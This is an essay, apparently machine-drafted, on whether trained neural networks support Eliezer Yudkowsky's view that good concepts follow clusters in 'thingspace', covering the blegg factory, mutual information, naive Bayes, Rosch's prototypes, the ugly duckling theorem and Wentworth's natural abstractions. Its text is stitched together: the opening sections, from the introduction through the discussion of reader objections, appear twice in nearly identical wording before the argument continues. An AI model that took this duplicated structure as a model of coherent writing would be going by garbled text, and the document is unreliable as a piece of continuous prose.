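# Do Trained Neural Networks Bear Out the View That Good Concepts Follow Clusters in the World?

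## The essays' claim that good words follow clusters of similar things

The concept *bird* includes robins, eagles and penguins but excludes bats. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about where such groupings come from. Some hold that people draw the lines to suit themselves and could have drawn them elsewhere. Others hold that better concepts follow divisions that exist before anyone names them, which Plato compared to carving nature at its joints. In early 2008 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, gave this second view a geometrical form in a series of blog essays. He asked readers to imagine *thingspace*, a space with a dimension for every property, in which each object is one point. The points bunch into *clusters*, regions where they are much denser than in the surrounding space. The *cluster view* is his claim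 that good concepts follow these clusters.

Neural networks offer a partial test of this claim. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them slightly over many examples to improve performance at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The trained network turns every word or picture it processes into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. No programmer decides where the points lie. If good concepts follow clusters in the world, one might expect a system that learned from data about the world to arrive at some of the same groupings. Testing this requires a more exact version of the claim than the picture alone provides, and Yudkowsky supplied most of one in the companion essays.

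### Objects as points

The picture comes from *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (8 February 2008), where Yudkowsky starts with colour. Blue is nearer to blue-green than to red, and writing the colours as amounts of red, green and blue lets us calculate how much nearer. Blue is 0:0:5, blue-green is 0:3:2 and red is 5:0:0, so the straight-line distance from blue is about 4.2 to blue-green and 7.1 to red.

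He then treats a robin the same way. Its mass and volume are one coordinate each, its DNA adds millions more, and its shape and colouring each need many. Heavier robins are also bigger, so plotting mass against volume puts the robins nearly along a line. When every bird in the world is on the map, robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons form many tight clusters close together near the centre. Eagles and falcons are a little way off, penguins and ostriches are farther out, and Abraham Lincoln is much farther away. Yudkowsky stipulates that distances on this map should match, as well as possible, how similar the birds look to people, and a different choice of distance could give different clusters.

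Nobody could build the full space. Yudkowsky conceded two weeks later that thingspace, with its overlapping dimensions for mass, volume and density, may be too poorly defined to have a size. He uses it as an aid to thought, to make two points.

On the classical view of definitions, which he attributes to Aristotle, a concept has necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning properties that all members have and no non-members have. A cluster need not have any such properties. In the central case, a mother conceives a child, bears it and raises it. Egg donors, surrogates and adoptive mothers each do only part of this, but they are still called mothers with a qualifier, as in "adoptive mother". Similarly, a man with nine fingers is still a human. So a definition such as "feathered flying things" works if it leads the listener to the birds, even though penguins don't fly. In *Similarity Clusters*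 Yudkowsky makes the same point with the story of Plato's Academy, whose members defined man as a featherless biped until Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. Nobody took the chicken for a man, because by then everyone had a richer idea of the group the definition referred to. The argument does not cover mathematical definitions. When a reader of the blog version of *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* asked for an exemption for them, another answered that the argument had only concerned empirical clusters.

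Yudkowsky also distinguishes the birds that exist from the mental category, which he pictures as a glow that is bright around robins and dim around ostriches. The birds come first. People observe how they are distributed, then form a category whose glow roughly overlays what they saw. This order makes the cluster view a claim about the world. Without it, the view would be only that people group things that strike them as similar, which hardly anyone denies.

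*Disguised Queries* uses an imaginary factory to show what the grouping is for. A worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque, and "rubes", which are red, cube-shaped, smooth, hard and translucent. About 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium and the rest contain palladium. The vanadium share is 95% for purple bleggs and 92% for hard ones. An object that looks like a blegg in every way but contains palladium belongs in the rube bin, because the factory wants the metal. Yet bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and the palladium ones glow just as often as the others, so anyone guessing whether this object glows should treat it as a blegg. Arguing over what it "really" is does not help with either decision. Yudkowsky remarks of such disputes that redrawing a boundary does not move the points in thingspace.

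### When a word earns its place

"Much denser than its surroundings" is still loose. Yudkowsky tightened it on 23 February 2008 in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, using information theory. The *entropy* of a variable X, written H(X), is the average number of yes/no questions that an ideal questioner needs to find out its value; in symbols, H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible values. The *mutual information* of two variables is the number of questions saved by taking them together:

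I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

It is zero when the variables are independent, meaning that the probability of every combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Otherwise it is positive.

Made-up figures for the blegg factory show how this applies to words. Two belts carry 200 objects each. On each belt, half the objects are blue and half are red, and half are eggs and half are cubes.

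| | Belt A | Belt B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue eggs | 50 | 82 |
| Blue cubes | 50 | 18 |
| Red eggs | 50 | 18 |
| Red cubes | 50 | 82 |
| H(colour) + H(shape) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| H(colour, shape) | 2 bits | 1.68 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |

On belt A, learning that an object is blue leaves the chance that it is an egg at 50%. On belt B, it raises that chance from 50% to 82%. The most efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a label about log₂(1/p) bits long, so "blue" and "egg" take one bit each on either belt. A single word for blue eggs would take log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits on belt A, as many as the two words it replaces, so it saves nothing. On belt B it would take log₂(1/0.41), or about 1.29 bits. The rare mixtures need longer labels there, at 3.47 bits each, but the average description still falls from 2 bits to 1.68, and the saving equals the mutual information.

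Yudkowsky's own example is "wiggin", an invented word for a person with green eyes and black hair. The word is justified if green eyes and black hair occur together more often than chance would predict. It is also justified if they don't, as long as people with both share some further trait, such as a taste for ketchup. For example, if all 50 blue eggs on Belt A contain vanadium and nothing else on the belt does, colour still doesn't help predict shape. But knowing both colour and shape is enough to tell whether an object contains vanadium, a gain of 0.81 bits, compared with 0.31 bits from colour alone. If neither condition holds, Yudkowsky calls the word a lie, or at least an error, because coining a word implies that the group is worth picking out. His rule is to "draw your boundaries around concentrations of unusually high probability density in Thingspace".

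One commenter pointed out that the best language would not simply minimise average message length, because some messages, such as those about tigers, are urgent though uncommon. That seems right, and it means that the rule leaves out what is at stake for the speaker. Another objected that a language built this way would have no words for rare but striking things like geniuses and albinos. This worries me less, partly because someone answered in the same thread that after naming the biggest clusters, speakers name the smaller ones and give them longer names.

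## The essays' claim that good words follow clusters of similar things

A concept sorts things. The concept *bird*, for example, includes robins, eagles and penguins but excludes bats. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about where these groupings come from. Some hold that people draw the lines to suit themselves and could have drawn them elsewhere. Others hold that the better concepts follow divisions that exist before anyone names them, as in Plato's image of carving nature at its joints. In early 2008 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, made a geometrical case for the second view in a series of blog essays. He asked readers to imagine a space, which he called *thingspace*, with a dimension for every property and a point for every object. The points form *clusters*, regions where they are much denser than in the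 surrounding space. Yudkowsky argued that good concepts follow these clusters, a position called the *cluster view* here.

Neural networks offer a partial test of this claim. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers gradually, over many examples, to improve the network's performance at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. The trained network turns every word or image it processes into a long list of numbers, which amounts to a point in a space. No programmer decided where the points should lie. If good concepts follow clusters in the world, one might expect a system that learned from data about the world to arrive at some of the same groupings. Checking this requires a more exact claim than the picture of clusters alone provides, and Yudkowsky supplied most of one in the companion essays.

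### Objects as points

The picture comes from Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (8 February 2008), which starts with colour. Blue is clearly nearer to blue-green than to red, but it is hard to say how much nearer. Writing each colour as amounts of red, green and blue lets us calculate the distances. If blue is 0:0:5, blue-green is 0:3:2 and red is 5:0:0, then the straight-line distance from blue is about 4.2 to blue-green and 7.1 to red.

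He then treats a robin the same way. Its mass and volume are one coordinate each, its shape and colouring are many each, and its DNA adds millions more. Heavier robins are also bigger, so their points lie nearly along a line when mass is plotted against volume. If every bird in the world is on the map, robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons form many tight clusters close together near the centre. Eagles and falcons are a little way off, penguins and ostriches are farther out, and Abraham Lincoln is far from all of them. Yudkowsky stipulates that distances on this map should match, as well as possible, how similar the birds seem to people. A different choice of distance could give different clusters.

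Nobody could build the full space. Yudkowsky conceded about two weeks later, in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, that thingspace, with its overlapping dimensions for mass, volume and density, may be too poorly defined to have a size. Thingspace is an aid to thought, and he first uses it to argue against definitions.

On the classical view, which he attributes to Aristotle, a concept has necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning properties that all members and only members have. A cluster may have no such properties. In the central case, a mother conceives, bears and supports her child. Egg donors, surrogates and adoptive parents each do only part of this, but are still called mothers with a qualifier. A man with nine fingers is still human. So a definition such as "feathered flying things" works if it leads the listener to the cluster of birds, even though penguins don't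 fly. In *Similarity Clusters* Yudkowsky makes the same point with the story of Plato's Academy, whose members defined man as a featherless biped until Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. Nobody mistook the chicken for a man, because by then everyone had a richer idea of the group that the definition picked out. Mathematical definitions are different. When a reader of the blog version of *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* asked for them to be exempted, another replied that the argument had only ever concerned empirical clusters.

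Yudkowsky also holds that the way things cluster in the world explains the categories people form. He distinguishes the birds that exist from the mental category, which he pictures as a glow that is bright around robins and dim around ostriches. People observe where birds fall in thingspace and form a category whose glow roughly overlays what they saw. This direction of explanation makes the cluster view a claim about the world. Without it, the view would be only that people group things that strike them as similar, which hardly anyone denies.

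*Disguised Queries* uses an imaginary factory to show that how to classify an object depends on the purpose. A worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque, and "rubes", which are red, cube-shaped, smooth, hard and translucent. About 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium and the rest contain palladium; the vanadium figure is 95% for purple bleggs and 92% for hard ones. An object that looks like a blegg in every way but contains palladium belongs in the rube bin, because the factory wants the metal. But almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and the palladium ones glow about as often as the others, so anyone guessing whether this object glows should treat it as a blegg. Arguing over what it "really" is settles neither question. Yudkowsky remarks of such disputes that redrawing a boundary doesn't move the points in thingspace.

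### When a word earns its place

"Much denser than its surroundings" is still loose. Yudkowsky tightened it on 23 February 2008 in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, using information theory. The *entropy* of a variable X, H(X) for short, is roughly the average number of yes/no questions that an ideal questioner needs to find out its value; in symbols, H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible values. The *mutual information* of two variables is the gap between their separate entropies and their joint entropy:

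I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

It is zero when the variables are independent, meaning that the probability of every combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Otherwise it is positive.

Made-up figures for the blegg factory illustrate how this applies to words. Two belts carry 200 objects each. On each belt, half the objects are blue and half are red, and half are eggs and half are cubes.

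| | Belt A | Belt B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue eggs | 50 | 82 |
| Blue cubes | 50 | 18 |
| Red eggs | 50 | 18 |
| Red cubes | 50 | 82 |
| H(colour) + H(shape) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| H(colour, shape) | 2 bits | 1.68 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |

On belt A, learning that an object is blue leaves the chance that it is an egg at 50%. On belt B, it raises that chance from 50% to 82%. The most efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a label about log₂(1/p) bits long. On either belt, "blue" and "egg" take one bit each. A special word for blue eggs would take log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits on belt A, the same as the two words it replaces, so it would save nothing. On belt B it would take log₂(1/0.41), or about 1.29 bits. The labels for the rare mixtures are longer there, at 3.47 bits each, but the average description still falls from 2 bits to 1.68. This saving equals the mutual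 information between color and shape.

Yudkowsky's example is "wiggin", an invented word for a person with green eyes and black hair. The word is justified if green eyes and black hair occur together more often than they would by chance. It can also be justified if they don't, provided that people with both share some further trait, such as a taste for ketchup. Suppose, for example, that all 50 blue eggs on belt A contain vanadium and nothing else on the belt does. Colour still gives no information about shape, but colour and shape together determine whether an object contains vanadium, a gain of 0.81 bits, whereas colour alone gives 0.31 bits. If neither condition holds, Yudkowsky calls the word a lie, or at least an error, because coining a word implies that the group is worth picking out. His rule is to "draw your boundaries around concentrations of unusually high probability density in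 Thingspace".

One reader objected in the comments that the best language would not simply minimise average message length, because some uncommon messages, such as those about tigers, are urgent. That seems right, and it means the rule leaves out what is at stake for the speaker. Another reader complained that a language built this way would have no words for rare but striking things like geniuses and albinos. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as someone in the same thread replied, speakers name the biggest clusters first and then give longer names to the smaller ones.

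### What knowing the category does

A week later, in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, Yudkowsky described good categories in another way, by how the other properties relate once the category is known. In his introductory example, a variable X has eight equally likely states, a variable Y has four, and the two are always both odd or both even. Learning either one therefore provides one bit of information about the other. But once someone knows whether the pair is odd or even, learning X doesn't help them predict Y any better. The parity *screens off* X from Y, or in the usual phrase, X and Y are *conditionally independent* given the parity.

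Belt B works the same way if its figures come from two kinds of object. Suppose 100 of the objects are bleggs, each with a 90% chance of being blue and, independently, a 90% chance of being an egg. The other 100 are rubes, for which each chance is 10%, again independently. The bleggs then come out as 81 blue eggs, 9 blue cubes, 9 red eggs and 1 red cube, and the rubes as 1 blue egg, 9 blue cubes, 9 red eggs and 81 red cubes, which together give the totals in the table. Across the whole belt, colour is good evidence of shape. Among the bleggs alone it is no evidence, because 90% are eggs whether they are blue (81 of 90) or red (9 of 10). The kind accounts for the entire correlation, so someone who knows an object's kind doesn't need to track how each property bears on the others.

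Statisticians call a method *naive Bayes* if it assumes that a thing's properties are independent of each other once its category is known. Yudkowsky admits that "naive" is fair because the assumption usually isn't quite true, and his own example of robins violates it. Robins form a dense cluster, but the heavier ones are still the bigger ones, so a bird's mass is informative about its volume even when we already know it is a robin. Density and conditional independence are therefore different tests of a category, and a group can do well on one and less well on the other. The essays don't discuss this difference at length.

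In *Neural Categories*, from 10 February, Yudkowsky had already drawn both possibilities as toy networks. Both have five units for an object's colour, shape, texture, luminance and interior. In Network 1, every unit connects to every other, and a connection gets stronger whenever the two units it joins are active together (Hebb's rule). If the input is a furred, egg-shaped, reddish purple object, activity passes back and forth until the network settles, with the luminance unit indicating that the object glows and the interior unit that it contains vanadium. Network 2 adds a central category unit for "blegg", which Network 1 lacks. The five property units connect to this unit and influence one another through it.

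Network 2 needs fewer connections than Network 1. For five properties it needs five rather than ten, and for a hundred it needs 100 rather than 4,950. It also produces its answer in one pass, while Network 1 may take a long time to settle or never settle, and may count the same evidence twice as signals pass back and forth. With the right settings, Network 2 is naive Bayes. On belt B, a blue object is nine times as likely to be a blegg as a rube, and so is an egg-shaped one. If each of those two connections has a weight equal to the logarithm of nine, and the central unit adds the weights and passes the sum through an S-shaped (logistic) curve, its output for a blue egg is 81/82, or 98.8%, which is the exact share of blue eggs on the belt that are bleggs.

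If red objects never glow, even when they are furred and otherwise like bleggs, Network 1's extra connections let it store the exception as one strong negative link between colour and luminance, which Network 2 cannot do. Neither network can easily handle a case in which sea-blue colour and a round shape each point to vanadium on their own but together always mean palladium. Yudkowsky comments that each design has built-in assumptions about what structure the environment is likely to have. He guesses, without direct evidence, that the brain is closer to Network 2 because that design is faster and more economical. Network 1 is the more useful warning for anyone looking for concepts in a trained network, because it behaves as though it had sorted its objects into kinds even though no single part of it holds the category.

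### Why the boundaries have to be simple

The density rule alone allows useless boundaries. A boundary can twist to enclose exactly the objects someone has already seen. It then contains only dense spots, but the next object will not fall precisely on any of them. Yudkowsky fixes this in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* by also requiring boundaries to be simple.

He argues by counting possible concepts, using an example from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* in which a learner has to work out which days are good for tennis. Days differ in sky (three values), temperature, humidity and wind (two values each), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. If a concept can be any set of days, there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 concepts. A learner open to all of them can conclude nothing about a day it has not seen, because for every concept that fits the evidence and includes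 that day, another fits equally well and excludes it. If the learner considers only rules that either fix a property or ignore it, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", just 109 concepts remain, including one that accepts no days. Adding a two-valued property for water temperature raises the number to 325, which about nine well-chosen examples can narrow to one.

The gap widens quickly as properties are added. With n yes/no properties, there are 2ⁿ possible objects and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible concepts, according to the LessWrong entry on *Superexponential Conceptspace*. Forty properties give more than a trillion possible objects, and an unrestricted learner would have to see every one. The restricted learner needs about 64 examples, provided its language can express the right answer. It cannot express "sunny or warm", for instance. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is nearly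 all inductive bias, meaning that the assumptions a learner starts with rule out far more concepts than the evidence does.

This weakens the cluster view somewhat. If the starting assumptions mostly determine the result, then the concepts a mind ends up with depend on what that mind finds simple as well as on where the points lie. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in the same essay, where he calls his own rule "a bit chicken-and-eggish" because nobody can measure how dense a region is without having already done some carving. That is hard to reconcile with the bird essay, where the world firmly comes first and categories follow. On a charitable reading, which is probably the intended one, the world determines which carvings are useful, and the learner brings a short list of carvings to try. Different learners would then agree only so far as their lists overlap.

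### Rosch, Wittgenstein and the charge of reinvention

Little of the basic picture was new in 2008. Wittgenstein had argued in 1953 that the things a word covers need not have anything in common, and that they are linked by a *family resemblance*, in which one thing shares a feature with a second, and the second shares a different feature with a third. Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested this idea in *Family Resemblances*. They took six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 items in each, and had 400 psychology students list the items' attributes, with a minute and a half for each item. In four of the categories only one attribute belonged to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes often didn't distinguish the category from others. For example, people eat every fruit, but they also eat many other things.

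Each item then got a score that rose with the number of other items sharing its attributes. Earlier groups of students had rated the same items for *typicality*, or how good an example of the category each one is. For instance, a chair is a very good example of furniture, while a telephone is a poor one. The scores closely matched the ratings. Typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category, and a further experiment found that they also share the fewest with neighbouring categories. Psychologists call the clearest cases of a category its *prototypes*. In the essays' terms, these are the points near the middle of the cluster. Researchers have since compared the same typicality ratings with the insides of networks.

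Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978) also contains the statistical half of the argument. It explains categories by two principles: people want the most information for the least mental effort, and the attributes of things come in correlated bundles, so that wings go with feathers more often than with fur. Together, these come close to Yudkowsky's account of when a word is worth having. Rosch is more careful than he is to say whose world she means. She is describing the *perceived* world, "not a metaphysical world without a knower", and she points out that a dog's world must include smells that no human can detect. She also suspects that people pick out "wings" as a separate attribute partly because they already have the category "bird", though she adds that wings and feathers do still go together. If she is right, categories partly shape the structure people perceive, a possibility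 that Yudkowsky's example of the glowing birds leaves out.

Yudkowsky acknowledged his debt to Rosch, whose chapter is cited in the notes to *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity* in the book edition of the essays, on the website Read the Sequences. The essay also reports that people's judgements about similar things can depend on the direction of comparison. People rate Mexico as more similar to the United States than the United States is to Mexico, and in a study by the psychologist Lance Rips they thought a disease more likely to spread from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins. Distance alone cannot explain these answers, because it is the same in both directions. Yudkowsky treats them as a bias in human judgement, as if people thought of Kansas as close to everywhere because it lies near the middle of the country. Psychologists have also disputed similarity as a basis for concepts.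 Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, argues that many everyday concepts are built around similarity clusters, but he also describes a "rationalist backlash" against such accounts after the 1970s.

Philosophers have mostly complained about who deserves credit for the ideas. Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, collects remarks by critics, typically graduate students writing online, who dismiss the essays as old analytic philosophy restated in computer-science terms. (LessWrong is the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded.) In 2020 Reason offered bounties to anyone who could find clear precedents, and later found that Yudkowsky openly cites many of his sources, among them the pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James. Reason concludes that recent analytic philosophy largely agrees with the essays and got there first. The critics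 are plainly right about family resemblance and prototypes. But precedent does not affect whether the claim is true, and the parts that matter most for testing it, the coding argument and the counting argument, come from information theory and machine learning.

### A few terms for describing networks

Yudkowsky chose what each unit in his toy networks stood for. Nobody makes that choice in a network trained on text or pictures, so researchers describe its internals geometrically. The network computes in stages called *layers*, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An *activation* is the list that one layer computes while the network processes one input (Yudkowsky uses the word for the level of a single unit). An *embedding* is the list a network uses to represent a word, a sentence or an image. Each of these lists is a vector, which can be pictured as a point or as an arrow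 from the origin to that point. A *direction* is the way an arrow points, whatever its length. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, researchers multiply the activation's entries by the matching entries of an arrow of length one pointing that way, then add up the results.

*Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For vectors a and b, it is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), where a·b is the same multiply-and-add operation and |a| is the length of a. It runs from 1 for arrows pointing the same way, through 0 for arrows at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Length makes no difference, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

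Researchers often look for clusters among such points using *k-means clustering*. The method starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The researcher chooses k beforehand, and the method divides the points into k groups even if no real gaps separate them.

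## What a trained network can and cannot show about the claim

K-means will divide any set of points into groups, so finding groups inside a network proves little by itself. How much a finding shows depends on what the network was trained on and which part of the cluster view is being tested. The view includes at least five claims, and evidence can support some while counting against others.

1. The data contain dense clusters. One check is to deal out the colours on belt B again at random, which produces something like belt A, with about 50 objects of each combination. If real data were no more clumped than a shuffled copy, that would count against the claim. So would properties that vary together but smoothly, with no thinly populated region between one kind and the next.
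2. A learner that only predicts or compresses will find the clusters, without anyone telling it the categories. A network that predicted well although nothing in its activations separated the kinds would count against this. The lack of a single "bird" unit would not, because Yudkowsky's Network 1 sorts bleggs from rubes without a category unit.
3. The learner's categories have typical centres and blurred edges. The contrary result would be categories with sharp borders in which a penguin sits as securely as a robin, as if the network had learned a definition.
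4. Different learners find the same clusters. Two networks that predict equally well but group things differently would count against this, especially if the difference persists as both improve.
5. Human words mostly match the clusters. Common words whose examples lie scattered across a network's space would be bad for this claim, and so would large, tight clusters that no language names. A small cluster without a name matters less, since speakers name the big ones first.

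If all networks learned the same clusters but people had no words for them, claim 4 would be true and claim 5 false. A network could also match human vocabulary perfectly in a world without clusters if it had learned its groupings from people.

### Learning from people's words

Copying is a serious possibility for language models, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. Take "wiggin", Yudkowsky's invented word for a person with green eyes and black hair. Suppose these traits occur together no more often than by chance, and people with both have nothing else in common. Suppose also that a superstition makes people write constantly that wiggins bring bad luck and make poor sailors. A network trained on this writing would predict it better by placing the uses of "wiggin" close together, away from words for other people. The resulting cluster is real, but it is in what people write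 rather than in the people described, so the word is still an error by Yudkowsky's rule.

Text-trained networks are therefore weak evidence that the world contains clusters (claim 1). They are also weak evidence that different learners agree (claim 4), because two networks trained on much the same web pages could agree because of the shared text. A match with human words (claim 5) is close to guaranteed. Such networks remain useful for claims 2 and 3, since nobody gave them a list of categories or labeled robins as more typical than penguins. Text also carries information about the world, since people write that robins fly largely because robins do fly.

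Networks trained on images or physical measurements matter more for claims 1 and 4, but human categories can influence these networks too. If every training photograph carries a label, the categories come from whoever wrote the labels. A network trained to match pictures with English captions will tend to pick up the distinctions that English makes. Even unlabelled photographs reflect what people chose to photograph, usually one whole object of a size they care about. Readings from scientific instruments avoid most of this, although scientists chose what to measure. Agreement between a language model and a network that has seen only unlabelled images is much stronger evidence than agreement between two language models.

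### The choice of distance

Yudkowsky stipulated that distances in thingspace should match how similar things seem to people. A network's distances need not match this, and the researcher has to choose how to measure them. In straight-line distance, (3, 4) is much nearer to (4, 3) than to (6, 8), at 1.4 against 5. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only direction, so it ranks (6, 8) as nearer.

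Training can also stretch the space without changing the network's behaviour. If one layer doubles an entry and the next layer halves its weight, every output stays the same, but objects that differ in that entry lie farther apart. So a cluster that shows up under only one measure of distance may be an artifact of scaling.

Counting how many properties two things share does not avoid these choices. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that, by this count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other, a result known as the ugly duckling theorem.

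The proof is short for three objects, such as a robin, a sparrow and Abraham Lincoln. Two descriptions count as the same property if they are true of the same objects. Each property is either true or false of each object, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 properties.

| An example of the property | Robin | Sparrow | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|---|
| has gills | no | no | no |
| has a red breast | yes | no | no |
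| has wings but no red breast | no | yes | no |
| has a beard | no | no | yes |
| has wings | yes | yes | no |
| has a red breast or a beard | yes | no | yes |
| has no red breast | no | yes | yes |
| has a heart | yes | yes | yes |

The robin and the sparrow share two properties, wings and a heart. The robin and Lincoln also share two, a heart and the property of having a red breast or a beard. The sparrow and Lincoln share a heart and the lack of a red breast. In every pair, each member also has exactly two properties that the other lacks. These counts are the same across pairs for any number of objects n. Every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because a property true of both members can be either true or false of each of the other n − 2 objects.

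Most people's first reaction is that "has a red breast or a beard" isn't a real property. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines several theories that admit fewer properties and finds that many of them still make all pairs equally similar. Removing properties that are true of nothing doesn't change how many properties any pair shares. Keeping only properties that belong to a single object leaves every pair with nothing in common. Blumson argues that the philosopher David Armstrong's influential theory, which rejects "or" and "not" properties but allows some "and" ones, fails in the same way because it leaves each object with only one property.

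Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and weight them. A property made by joining others with "or" should weigh no more than its parts, and one made with "and" should weigh no less. For instance, if the last three rows of the table count once each and the others three times, the robin and the sparrow share a weight of 4 out of 12 for the properties that either has, or one third. Lincoln and either bird share 2 out of 12, or one sixth, so the birds now belong together.

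Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Nelson Goodman thought they reflected what people find important, while David Lewis thought some properties were objectively more natural than others. Blumson leaves the question open, but defenders of the cluster view need an answer, because if the weights depend only on human interests, so do the clusters. Goodman had a related puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour word that applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well. Watanabe later treated this puzzle and his ugly duckling theorem as cases of one general theorem, in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986).

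### Weights from prediction

Prediction is the most promising way to weight properties without relying on taste. Knowing that an animal has wings helps someone guess whether it has feathers and lays eggs, much more than knowing that it has a red breast or a beard. A network trained to predict learns to rely on the properties that reduce its errors, so training sets the weights without anyone choosing them.

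This works only because real properties aren't spread evenly over the possible ones. Suppose a learner finds that the robin and the sparrow share some hidden property and has to guess whether Lincoln has it too. Of the eight possible properties, two are true of both birds, and one of those is also true of Lincoln. If all eight are equally likely, the guess is no better than a coin toss. A careful version of claim 1 would therefore be that the data contain clusters under weights that help to predict many other things. That is weaker than the map of birds suggests, but it can still be false, as it is on belt A, where no weighting makes colour a guide to shape.

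Zack Davis, who has written several LessWrong essays on where to draw category boundaries, gives a different account of what depends on the person and what depends on the world. An agent's values determine which properties it cares about predicting, and so which *subspace* (a selection of thingspace's dimensions) it looks at. Within that subspace, the clusters depend on how things are. Dolphins can, without contradiction, cluster with fish if the dimensions concern body shape and life in water, and with mammals if they concern anatomy and descent. But Davis rules out moving the boundary to suit oneself. Someone may not care what colour Watanabe's ducks are, but calling the black one white won't help them predict anything about it.

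His other example is a sorter whose employer gives him the title "Vice President of Sorting" without changing his job. The new title changes only one dimension, what his business card says. If that dimension isn't correlated with anything else about the job, nobody has a reason to cluster by it.

Davis came to doubt that the formula for distance mattered much. The number 2 is nearer to 3 than to 12,342, but if all that matters is whether a number is odd or even, 2 and 12,342 belong together. In both cases, the grouping depends on the choice of feature. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in their exchange that starting from a chosen list of features gets things backwards. On his view, a learner finds summaries of its raw input that make separate parts of the input conditionally independent. These summaries are the features, and the learner then looks for summaries of them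 in the same way.

Davis had asked how a camera's pixels become a tidy list of properties, and this at least outlines an answer. It also suits neural networks better than the picture of thingspace does, because a network receives pixels or pieces of words and has to build its own dimensions. The learner still has starting assumptions, though. Some image networks, for example, are designed on the assumption that pictures show three-dimensional scenes.

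### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) turns this idea into a prediction about many kinds of minds. It starts from the observation that most of the detail in a system makes no difference far away from it. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but a few quantities such as pressure and temperature cover nearly everything that matters outside the box. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most systems allow short summaries like this, that the summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. The slides of a Topos Institute talk on the subject, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, treat language as clustering, with trees, pencils and apples as the examples.

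The hypothesis thus includes claims 4 and 5 but replaces density with usefulness at a distance. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, separates the hypothesis from his mathematical account of what the shared concepts are. That account could be wrong even if minds do converge.

The mathematics has since become more definite. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world but may explain those parts with different hidden variables. Each variable must screen off one part from the other. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers.

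Alice's variable must also be *redundant*, meaning that either part of the world is enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two distant regions of the gas are independent once the temperature is known, and the temperature can be determined from either one. Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable screens the two regions off from each other, so it must determine any information common to both, including Alice's variable. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use a complete description of either region as his variable, and Alice's would then have to be recoverable from that region alone.

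Belt B shows how hard this requirement is to meet. Whether an object is a blegg or a rube screens off colour from shape, but colour alone identifies the kind only 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose the objects instead had ten properties, each as reliable as colour and independent of the others given the kind, split into two sets of five. A majority vote within either set would identify the kind 99.1% of the time, and the five properties together would leave only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty. A category is therefore close to guaranteed to translate if many properties indicate it, but not if only two do.

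The guarantee depends on variables that meet both conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents. These don't always exist, even approximately. The proof also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that without natural latents, agents can make identical predictions and still describe the world in very different ways, a possibility the philosopher W. V. Quine is well known for raising. So the theorem gives conditions under which claim 4 must be true, but only measurement can establish how often trained networks meet them.

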